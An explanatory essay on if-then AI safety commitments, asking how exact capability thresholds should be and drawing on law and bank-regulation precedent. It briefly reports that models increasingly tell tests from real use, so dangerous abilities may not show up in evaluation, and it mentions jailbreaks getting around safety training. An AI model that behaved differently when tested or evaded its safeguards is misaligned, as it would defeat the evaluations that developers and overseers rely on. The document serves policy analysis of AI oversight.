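# Exact but fallible capability definitions in AI safety commitments

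## What is an if-then safety commitment, and how exact can its trigger be?

An if-then safety commitment is a conditional promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI). The developer names a dangerous ability that its models may one day have and the safeguards that ability would require, and promises to have those safeguards in place by the time a model has the ability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model. The ability in the "if" part is the capability threshold, which triggers the rest of the promise.

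Some companies define these triggers with a number that anyone with the right records could check. Others use phrases such as "significantly help", which someone has to interpret when assessing an actual model. The wording determines whether outsiders can tell that a trigger has been met.

### The form of the promise

Holden Karnofsky described the form of if-then commitments in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The primer's running example is about chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of them want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

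The "if" in Karnofsky's example is a model that can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes specify that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. A "substantial chance" is, for instance, more than 10 percent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

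The "then" covers both use and storage. The developer may offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer may keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could use to run an unrestricted copy) only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

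If-then commitments are attractive partly for political reasons. People who think such a model is imminent can expect real safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come can expect to pay for little beyond testing. Painter (2025) makes the same point in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, drawing on his experience as METR's policy director. He adds that a written mapping from abilities to safeguards leads companies to hire security and safety staff they would not otherwise have hired.

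### Who has made such promises

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and the start-up Magic in July 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below its thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

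Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025, nine of which included capability thresholds. Eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise to publish, including all three Chinese ones, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Legislators have since adopted a mild form of the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for risk tiers that are "measurable".

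Few published thresholds are exact in a strict sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* described fuller frameworks from five leading companies, but found that these still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

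### Harm, threshold and test

Discussions of these policies often conflate the feared harm, the capability threshold that stands for the harm, and the proxy test that stands for the threshold. In Karnofsky's example, the harm is a mass-casualty attack, the threshold is the ability to guide a novice to a weapon, and the proxy test might be a set of virology questions. When the developer makes a decision, it has only test results, so it has to infer the ability from the score and the danger from the ability. Either inference can produce a false alarm, in which the trigger fires without the danger, or a miss, in which the danger is present but the trigger does not fire.

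A capability threshold may not track harm closely. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, himself mentions that a model might help a would-be terrorist choose a better overall strategy without coaching anyone through laboratory work. A threshold based on step-by-step advice would miss that danger. Conversely, if effective controls on DNA synthesis kept a weapon out of a novice's reach however good the advice, a model could meet the threshold without adding much danger. Readers can rarely examine the link between threshold and harm because, as the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes, many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their real-world impact.

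The link between threshold and test is weak for a different reason. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, in which they would give determined people of ordinary talent some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group. Karnofsky's primer describes several substitutes. One of the closest has participants carry out laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. A cheaper option starts with a human expert who plays the part of a future model and advises novices over a chat channel. Researchers then turn the transcripts into automated questions and see whether a model can answer as the expert did. The substitutes furthest from the ideal are simple question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry, which were the most common kind when he wrote the primer.

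A model that could guide a novice through the whole project could surely answer the textbook questions, so a model that fails them probably lacks the ability, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model has it. In February 2026, Anthropic described being in a "zone of ambiguity" of this kind with biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not argue strongly from the same results that the risk was high. Several developers responded to this problem in 2025 by applying stricter safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

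Test scores can mislead in other ways too. A model may pass because it memorised similar tasks during training, which causes a false alarm. It may also fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, which causes a miss. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a dangerous ability may not show up in testing. Developers can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a threshold is near, which reduces misses but adds false alarms.

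### Tripwire capabilities and limit evaluations

In his December 2024 paper for Carnegie, Karnofsky tried to tighten both links. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He calls the ability in the "if" part a tripwire capability. A good one needs a plausible route to harm, with either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards have to be difficult enough to need preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones at once. The ability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon. He offers six candidates, ranging from advising novices on weapons to automating AI research.

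His remaining requirement is that the description of a tripwire be definite enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, by which he means the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, a limit evaluation might test whether a model can guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Designers can then build cheaper tests by looking for tasks that any model able to pass the limit evaluation must also be able to do.

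Karnofsky complained that phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance" in the company policies of the time gave test designers too little guidance. The vagueness did no harm while models failed the easy tests, because such models were far from the threshold on almost any reading, but it begins to matter once models pass those tests. Companies noticed the problem too, and Painter reports that they often asked METR which specific tests could stand in for each tripwire.

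A limit evaluation is not conclusive, because a model might pass it and still add little danger outside the laboratory. Karnofsky answers that by then the developer would have no practical way left to find out, so it should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act on that assumption.

Even a definition with a number in it can leave room for dispute. Suppose a developer takes the 10 percent in the weapons example literally and gives 20 novices a harmless task of equal difficulty. If each novice has exactly a one-in-ten chance of success, all 20 will fail in about 12 percent of such trials (0.9 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.12). The developer would need 29 participants to bring that below 5 percent. For outsiders to apply the definition without argument, it would have to specify the size of the trial and whether an unclear result counts as meeting the threshold.

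### How a definition can be wrong

A definition is a decision about how to use words, so it is neither true nor false. A company might decide to call a model "dangerous in biology" if it scores above 80 on a certain test. Experiments cannot refute that definition, but they can refute the company's reason for choosing it, which is the belief that models scoring above 80 are dangerous and models scoring below 80 are not.

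Let D stand for "the model meets the definition" and H for "without the safeguards, the model would make the feared harm substantially more likely". The belief behind the threshold is that D and H are either both true or both false. A false alarm is D without H, and a miss is H without D. Calling a threshold wrong means claiming that such cases exist or that there is good reason to expect them. Anthropic relied on something like this sense in May 2026, when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of how an AI system could lead to a given harm.

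People can discover a mismatch only if they agree on whether D holds, and a vague definition makes that hard. If a model that the developer had cleared later contributes to a disaster, the developer can say that the help was never "significant" in the sense it intended, and a critic can say that it obviously was. Neither can show that the definition failed, because they disagree about what it covered. An exact definition would settle whether it covered the model.

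However, exact wording is not enough without evidence about H from outside the definition, such as a laboratory trial or a real incident. Safeguards make that evidence harder to interpret. If the trigger fires and the developer restricts the model, one would expect no attack whether the alarm was true or false.

A deliberately falsifiable definition is an exact definition that its writers adopt as their best present guess, even though they expect D and H to diverge. They word it so that they can detect the failure and correct the definition. Karnofsky took a similar approach to his own tripwires, making them as definite as he could while granting that further analysis might undermine the case for any of them.

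### Five triggers, from exact to loose

Triggers already in use vary widely in how much they leave to interpretation. A count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model is one of the most exact. California's Senate Bill 53 uses this measure of computing power to decide which developers it covers. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the amount they use as "extraordinarily high". Three of the other examples below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026.

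| Trigger | Where it appears | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | California's Senate Bill 53 | Records of the chips and their running time, and a rule on which training runs count |
| Scores on public benchmarks of dangerous abilities | xAI's risk management framework | Access to the model, the questions and the exact test settings |
| "Double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities | Anthropic's policy, on automated research | An agreed measure of capability, the earlier rate of progress, and internal evidence of what caused the change |
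| Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's policy, on weapons | A trial with a control group, and agreement on how large a difference is significant |
| "A strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Anthropic's policy, as the standard for safeguards | The developer's full reasoning and evidence, and a shared idea of what makes an argument strong |

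The order doesn't show which trigger follows the danger most closely. Computing power is easy to count, but it is an input to training, and two models trained with the same amount may differ widely in what they can do. "Significantly help" is much closer to the harm people fear but much harder to apply.

Only part of the progress trigger is arithmetic. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81-fold growth. But the policy also requires that automation be a "plausible" cause of a substantial part of the speed-up, and that can't be calculated. Much of the evidence is also internal to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and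 extensive other non-public data, yet concluded only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

An outsider could use a controlled trial to measure how much better novices do with the model than without it, but not to settle whether the difference is "significant" in the policy's sense. OpenAI fixes the point of comparison in its own weapons threshold, which a model reaches only if it provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" relative to the tools available in 2021. This removes one source of dispute, but people could still disagree about how much assistance is meaningful.

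"A strong argument" is strictly part of the "then" side. It is the standard that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry once a model has crossed a threshold, though the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic chose this form because it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two reviewers could read the same file and disagree, so Anthropic suggests that third parties should ultimately determine which arguments are adequate.

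## When does the law prefer an exact rule to a general standard?

Lawmakers faced the choice between exact and loose wording long before AI developers did. A legislature that wants safe roads can forbid driving faster than 70 miles per hour or require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty to drive reasonably a standard. Most legal systems use both, and there is a large literature on when each works better.

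### When someone settles the content

The best-known economic account is Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, when ruling on whether someone acted reasonably. Either way, someone has to work out, for example, how fast a careful person would drive on a wet road at night. The legislature can do this in advance for all drivers, or a court can do it later for one.

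*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when that detail is set. A rule can be simple, such as one speed limit for every road, or complicated, such as a table of limits by road, weather and vehicle. A court that applies a standard can likewise consider two facts or twenty. Rules have a reputation for being crude partly because people compare simple rules with complicated standards.

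Kaplow compares rules and standards by their costs and their effects on behaviour. A rule costs more to write because lawmakers must study situations in advance, including some that may never arise, but it costs less to use than a standard, under which each person has to guess what a judge would decide and a judge may then have to decide it. The more often people apply a norm, the easier it is to justify the initial cost of a rule. Rules also have an advantage when people can cheaply find out what the law requires before they act, because their conduct is then more likely to follow it.

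Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper can depend on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 to apply. After *n* applications, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 5*n*. These totals are equal when 4*n* = 90, or *n* = 22.5, so the rule is cheaper overall from the 23rd application onwards.

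Exact rules also produce mistakes. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) counted a poor fit between a rule and its purpose among the costs of using rules. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it omits conduct that it should cover. A 70 mph speed limit penalises a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road and spares a reckless one doing 65 in fog. With capability thresholds, over-inclusion produces false alarms and under-inclusion produces misses.

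If the rule's poor fit adds an average cost of 2 to each application in the example, the break-even point doubles to 45 applications. If it adds 4 or more, the rule never becomes cheaper than the standard. If the drafter has to replace the rule regularly, at a cost of 100 each time, each new version must last for more than 25 applications, or the standard will be cheaper in the long run.

Kaplow's distinction between timing and detail suggests a partial answer to the problem of fit. Much of the misfit comes from a rule's simplicity, and a drafter who puts in the work to write a more complicated rule can reduce both kinds of error. An exact capability threshold could therefore combine several tests and exceptions rather than rely on a single score, as long as its drafters settle them in advance.

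### Few models and slow safeguards

Courts handle thousands of speeding cases, but a developer might assess only six new models a year. At that rate, it would take almost four years to reach the break-even point of 22.5 assessments. On Kaplow's account, this low frequency seems a good reason to prefer a standard.

The cost of drafting an exact capability definition is a weak reason to leave the wording vague. If the twelve companies with published safety policies shared one definition and each tested two models a year, the savings from using it would exceed the drafting cost within the first year. That cost is also tiny compared with the catastrophes the definition is meant to prevent.

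Rarity matters more because it limits what the drafter can know. Someone writing a traffic rule can study millions of journeys, while someone writing a threshold for weapons advice has few models to learn from and hopes never to see the event that would show where the danger begins. More advance study can't fully make up for the missing cases, so waiting may have some benefit.

An exact definition can also be expensive to apply. In the example, checking a case against the rule costs a fifth as much as applying the standard, which is plausible for a radar gun and a speed limit. But an exact threshold for weapons advice might require a controlled laboratory trial with dozens of novices, while a panel of biologists could form an opinion from existing results in much less time. If the exact test costs more every time, it will never be the cheaper option, however often it is used, and only its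 effect on behaviour can justify it.

Advance notice is the strongest effect of that kind. A driver who sees a speed sign can slow down in seconds. But a developer that learns its newest model needs protection from a foreign intelligence service has to hire people and rebuild its systems, which it cannot do in the week before a release.

To prepare, a developer must know which safeguards to build and roughly when it will need them. If the safeguards are described precisely, the developer knows what to build even if the trigger is loose. An exact trigger helps with timing, because the developer can track its models' results and estimate when they will cross a fixed threshold. It can't do that with a trigger like "significantly help" until someone decides how much help is significant.

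A company that interprets its own policy could decide early what a standard requires and plan accordingly, so it faces less uncertainty than a driver who has to wait for a court. Outsiders still have to guess. In law, they can guess less over time because each published ruling clarifies what counts as reasonable care, but company policies have no independent judge to issue such rulings. The developer also knows far better than anyone else what it would lose from a delay, and under a standard it can use that knowledge to argue for a convenient reading.

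### The duty to get out of the truck

A court can try to settle a general rule in a single case instead of letting it develop slowly through precedent. The US Supreme Court did this for railway crossings in 1927, then limited the rule in 1934.

Nathan Goodman was driving a truck in daylight towards a railway crossing he knew well. A railway building 243 feet up the line blocked his view of the track until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles per hour. A train travelling at 60 miles per hour or more came from behind the building and killed him. His widow sued the railway and won before a jury, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

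The legal question was whether Goodman had taken reasonable care. His widow's lawyers calculated that he had about a second and a half to react once he could see past the building. They argued that no fixed standard could settle every crossing accident in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railway in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near "must stop and get out of his vehicle". Holmes accepted that juries generally decide questions of care, but he thought that a clear standard of conduct (a rule, in Kaplow's terms) "should be laid down once for all by the Courts".

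Holmes's rule has the same form as an if-then commitment. Its trigger is loose, because people can disagree about whether a driver could have been sure, but the required response is exact.

John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, later came to a crossing where box cars on a side track hid the main line. He stopped, looked and listened, and heard neither bell nor whistle. He drove across the side track, and a passenger train hit his truck on the main line. The trial judge ruled for the railway without letting the jury decide, and the appeals court agreed because Pokora had not climbed down and walked ahead to look, as *Goodman* required.

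Justice Benjamin Cardozo criticized the rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934). Getting out to look, he wrote, is an uncommon precaution, "very likely to be futile, and sometimes even dangerous". A train at 30 miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a track that was clear when the driver looked may not be clear once he is back in his seat and moving. Pokora also had no good place to leave the truck. If he left it on the side track, the railway might have shunted the box cars into it. If he left it near the curb, he would have had to walk so far back that whatever he had seen would be out of date. The Court limited *Goodman* and sent the case back so that a jury could judge Pokora's conduct.

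Cardozo agreed that Goodman's widow should have lost. Goodman had 18 feet of clear space in which he could have seen the train. But Cardozo objected to the general remark Holmes had added, which the facts of the case did not require. He wrote that courts should be cautious about turning standards of behaviour into rules of law, especially when there is "no background of experience" behind them.

Holmes's rule failed because he hadn't done the advance study that a good rule requires. He generalised from one crossing, and other crossings were different. Frequency alone can't explain the failure, since motorists crossed railway lines so often that a good rule would have been well worth the work of writing it. Holmes's rule also can't have given much notice, since few truck drivers read Supreme Court opinions.

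The exactness of Holmes's rule did make it easier to correct. Holmes had named a specific act, so Cardozo could ask whether that act would have helped Pokora and explain why it probably wouldn't. A general duty of care would have been harder to refute. Still, the correction took more than six years, and lower courts were confused in the meantime. Cardozo also replaced the rule with the jury's judgment and did not attempt a better rule. Holmes had expected his rule to be permanent. If he had expected it to fail in some cases, he would have had a reason to look for crossings like Pokora's before announcing it.

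### Fixed ratios for failing banks

Congress turned to rules in 1991 after a bad experience with discretion in bank supervision. Critics blamed federal supervisors for acting too late and too gently during the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American lenders. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by Congress's auditor of federal agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that supervisors could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 troubled-bank cases it reviewed. It recommended tripwires that would compel them to act.

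The resulting law introduced a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories, mainly by their capital. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the ratios then in force. "Tier 1" is the most reliable kind of capital, mostly shareholders' equity, and risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

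| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of average total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
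| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank that misses a single ratio drops into a lower category. A bank with ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 percent is undercapitalised because of the last figure, and anyone with its accounts can check this. The bank must then adopt a plan to restore its capital. Supervisors generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. The law also left them some discretion. They could downgrade a bank for unsafe practices, and a companion section let them act on poor management or bad loans, though GAO found they had made limited use of that section.

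The first severe test of prompt corrective action was the financial crisis that began in 2007. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without first entering those categories. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action and 29.1 percent for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the system had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

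The capital triggers missed 25 failures entirely, but more often they fired too late. Nearly half of the banks that crossed a trigger and failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. A bank's loans can go bad well before its capital shrinks. In early 2008, nonperforming loans were about 4.5 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1.25 percent at healthy ones. GAO built a statistical model that used earnings, loan quality and other measures as well as capital. When applied to early 2008, the model's estimated chance of failure over the next year averaged 20 percent for banks that later failed without crossing a trigger and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

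False alarms are harder to count. Only 30 of the 569 banks were still open and out of trouble at the end of the period, and the intervention may have saved some of them. GAO noted that a more sensitive trigger would catch more troubled banks in time but also subject more healthy ones to costly intervention. How sensitive the trigger should be depends on which error costs more.

Supervisors' judgment gave earlier warning than the capital ratios did, but they often failed to act on it, which weakens the case that Congress should have left the matter to judgment. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed a trigger.

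The ratios did eventually force action. Supervisors told GAO that the system helped state officials close hopeless banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The 90-day limit also gave potential buyers time to examine a bank's books, which led to higher bids. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund, said that banks often held more capital than the law required to stay clear of the triggers. Kaplow's account predicts this when people know in advance where the line is. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the inspectors general of the bank regulators, found that supervisors had used the triggers appropriately and attributed the poor results to the reliance on capital and the severity of the downturn.

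GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider additional triggers. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, as GAO later noted, but other signs were bad. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent for similar banks. Supervisors raised concerns about the two banks as early as 2018 but did not escalate them in time. The Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating concerns often contained no measurable criteria.

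GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on something other than capital, but as of February 2026, Congress had not acted. Researchers had been warning since the 1990s that capital is a late signal, and exact ratios let people count the failures bank by bank. Supervisors also had more than 8,000 banks to learn from, far more cases than any AI developer will have. Exact wording helped people see that the definition was poor, but it gave nobody the power to replace it. No one could force Congress to reconsider its ratios the way an injured man's appeal had forced the Court to reconsider its rule in *Pokora*.

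### Rules and principles for AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed application of this literature to AI. It discusses what governments should require of developers, and uses the term "principles" where Kaplow uses "standards". In Kaplow's account, a judge supplies the content of a standard after the event. In the system Schuett and colleagues describe, the company interprets the principle and decides how to comply, and a regulator then checks whether its conduct is consistent with the principle. This gives the developer a larger part in deciding what the law means than it has under Kaplow's standards.

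They advise starting with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Some requirements could be rules from the start, such as a legal requirement that developers test every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release.

The chapter offers four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be, and the answers conflict for capability thresholds. Two of the questions are whether people understand the risk well and whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it. For catastrophic misuse of AI, the answer to both is largely no, which favours principles. The other two are how much legal certainty matters and whether companies' incentives match the public interest. These favour rules, because certainty is valuable when safeguards take a long time to put in place, and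 Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest.

They lean towards principles because they believe regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They grant that readers who reject their assumptions might prefer more rules. Their argument is weaker for voluntary policies, where a company may face no regulator able to assess its interpretation of a principle.

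The examples that Schuett and colleagues give show that both rules and principles can go wrong. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US biosafety levels for laboratories, which are detailed rules that even cover where to place sinks for handwashing. Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows how a company can game a rule. American nuclear regulation started with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and yet seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite order for AI. An important difference, they note, is that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry did, while AI regulators know less.

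Later writers have taken both sides. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends principles-based requirements for the United Kingdom, citing Schuett and colleagues. It also recommends a regulator flexible enough to keep the rules from becoming rigid. By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the view that rapid technological change demands similarly rapid lawmaking "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong".

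*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) argues for making the triggers themselves more exact by replacing under-specified thresholds with a shared list of precursory capabilities, meaning abilities that come before the dangerous one. Experts from industry, universities and government would agree on the list through a standards body. This would spread the work of drafting over many developers, which answers much of the objection that each of them tests only a few models. But Schuett and colleagues warn that standards bodies can be slow to update their documents when many parties have to agree, and a list of AI capabilities may need frequent updates.

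A trigger may stop tracking the danger, whoever writes it. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock study legal rules that depend on a proxy, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Careless drafting or an unforeseen technical development can break the link between the proxy and the rule's purpose, making the rule useless or harmful. They suggest ways to draft rules that avoid this or reduce its effects.

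When a measure fails in AI, the usual response has been to replace it, for example by building a harder benchmark once models master the old one. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026) argues that this treats each failure as a local technical fault, when measures in general degrade once people optimise for them. It proposes oversight that can detect when its own measures are losing accuracy and reform itself in response. In bank regulation, GAO reports have provided this detection for decades, but no procedure obliges anyone to change the ratios.

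## Why adopt an exact definition that is expected to be wrong?

Supporters of exact capability definitions have seldom claimed that the definitions are accurate. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, used 50 percent success on a listed set of tasks as its trigger for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In the same document, Anthropic promised "course corrections" as it learned more. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano praised the policy for naming concrete test results but called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary".

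One reason to accept an imperfect definition is lack of time. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that companies might wait years for thorough research on every threshold. They were already building stronger models without that research, so he thought they should commit to safeguards without it too. But a company in a hurry could just as easily adopt a loosely worded trigger, so the case for exact wording needs other arguments.

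### Breaches that outsiders can see

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023) asked companies to state in advance how much risk they would accept. He argued that stated limits make a commitment falsifiable and stop a company from changing its standard later. Anthropic had written that a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, was "unlikely" to be able to persist on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean a chance of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarming, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000.

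Campos wanted the numerical threshold to apply to the harm itself, for example a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. He regarded capabilities as mere symptoms of risk. METR, then called ARC Evals, had suggested a trigger that a model would meet if its help let most people with a life sciences degree match unaided specialists at developing a bioweapon. Campos asked why the line should be at "most people", and whether it would be fine if only 10 percent could do it.

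The limit Campos wanted on the probability of harm would answer his question, but outsiders would struggle to check it. Two experts can read the same test results and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 percent and 1 percent, and neither can prove the other wrong. But they can count how many graduates succeeded in a trial. A capability definition is less directly tied to harm than a probability limit, but it is easier to see when a company has breached it.

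Breaches of an exact promise are easy to see, which can also discourage companies from promising anything, since a company without a promise has nothing to break. Someone who had helped draft Anthropic's testing methods raised this worry in a reply to Christiano, and suggested that anyone criticising one company's policy should also name the prominent companies without a policy and say that they are worse. That relies on critics choosing to do so, and a definition that applied to every developer would remove the problem more reliably.

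### Less room for motivated reasoning

The people who apply a capability threshold usually work for the company that stands to lose if it is crossed. This matters even if they are honest. If a result is borderline and a launch is three weeks away, they will probably be inclined toward the reading of "significant" that permits the launch.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In a personal post in February 2026, he wrote that the company's risk assessment had felt "subject to distortive pressure". The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next thresholds. He saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting models heavily enough to have a similar effect. This gives an assessor who knows the consequences a strong reason to conclude that a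 model has not reached a threshold.

An exact definition has a company decide before anyone knows which product the decision will delay. Testing can still require judgment, because someone has to choose how to prompt the model and which tools to give it. The definition can settle some of these choices. The person who replied to Christiano listed several conditions that mattered for Anthropic's early tests, such as counting a task as passed at a 10 percent success rate and spending about $1,000 of computing on each task. But the list also called for "good" supporting software, and people can disagree about what counts as good, so exact wording reduces the number of convenient choices without eliminating them. Karnofsky accepts that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning, though he thinks rigid ones can bind a company to the wrong things.

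### A fixed target for engineers

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that adopting such a policy forces a developer to turn general caution into specific commitments, and so decide which protections and tests it needs most urgently. Anthropic's preparations for ASL-3 give this some support. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) without something very like its policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy pressured them to.

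Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partners selling the models elsewhere ran the same checks. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities, and the written goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

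A fixed target can also direct effort to the wrong place. The same policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few security measures, especially limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many smaller, duller improvements as a result. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access. The urgency disappeared when they turned to the next level, whose goals Karnofsky calls "daunting and abstract".

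Most of this evidence supports describing the safeguards precisely, since the weapons trigger itself used the word "significantly".

An exact trigger would mainly help developers estimate how long they have to prepare. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) calls OpenAI's own threshold "hardly falsifiable" and proposes that developers halt once a model's time horizon reaches two months. A model's time horizon, as METR estimates it, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The proposal uses two months because a good researcher might need about that long to write a paper for a leading conference. The post acknowledges that this figure is somewhat arbitrary, but having an exact figure made it possible to estimate from the trend at the time that developers had roughly two years to prepare.

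### Disputes that narrow to one sentence

People can agree on a conditional promise even when they disagree about much else. *The current state of RSPs* (2024) observes that people who expect warning signs at different times may still agree on what to do when a particular sign appears. Christiano hoped published policies would be a focal point for debate and for pressure on companies to improve.

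A written threshold can settle some arguments quickly. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered a charge about the company's ASL-4 thresholds by naming two of them, one for weapons and one for automated AI research. He added that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before its release and had published the evaluations. His answer showed that the thresholds existed, but readers still had to decide whether the evaluations justified concluding that the model was below both thresholds.

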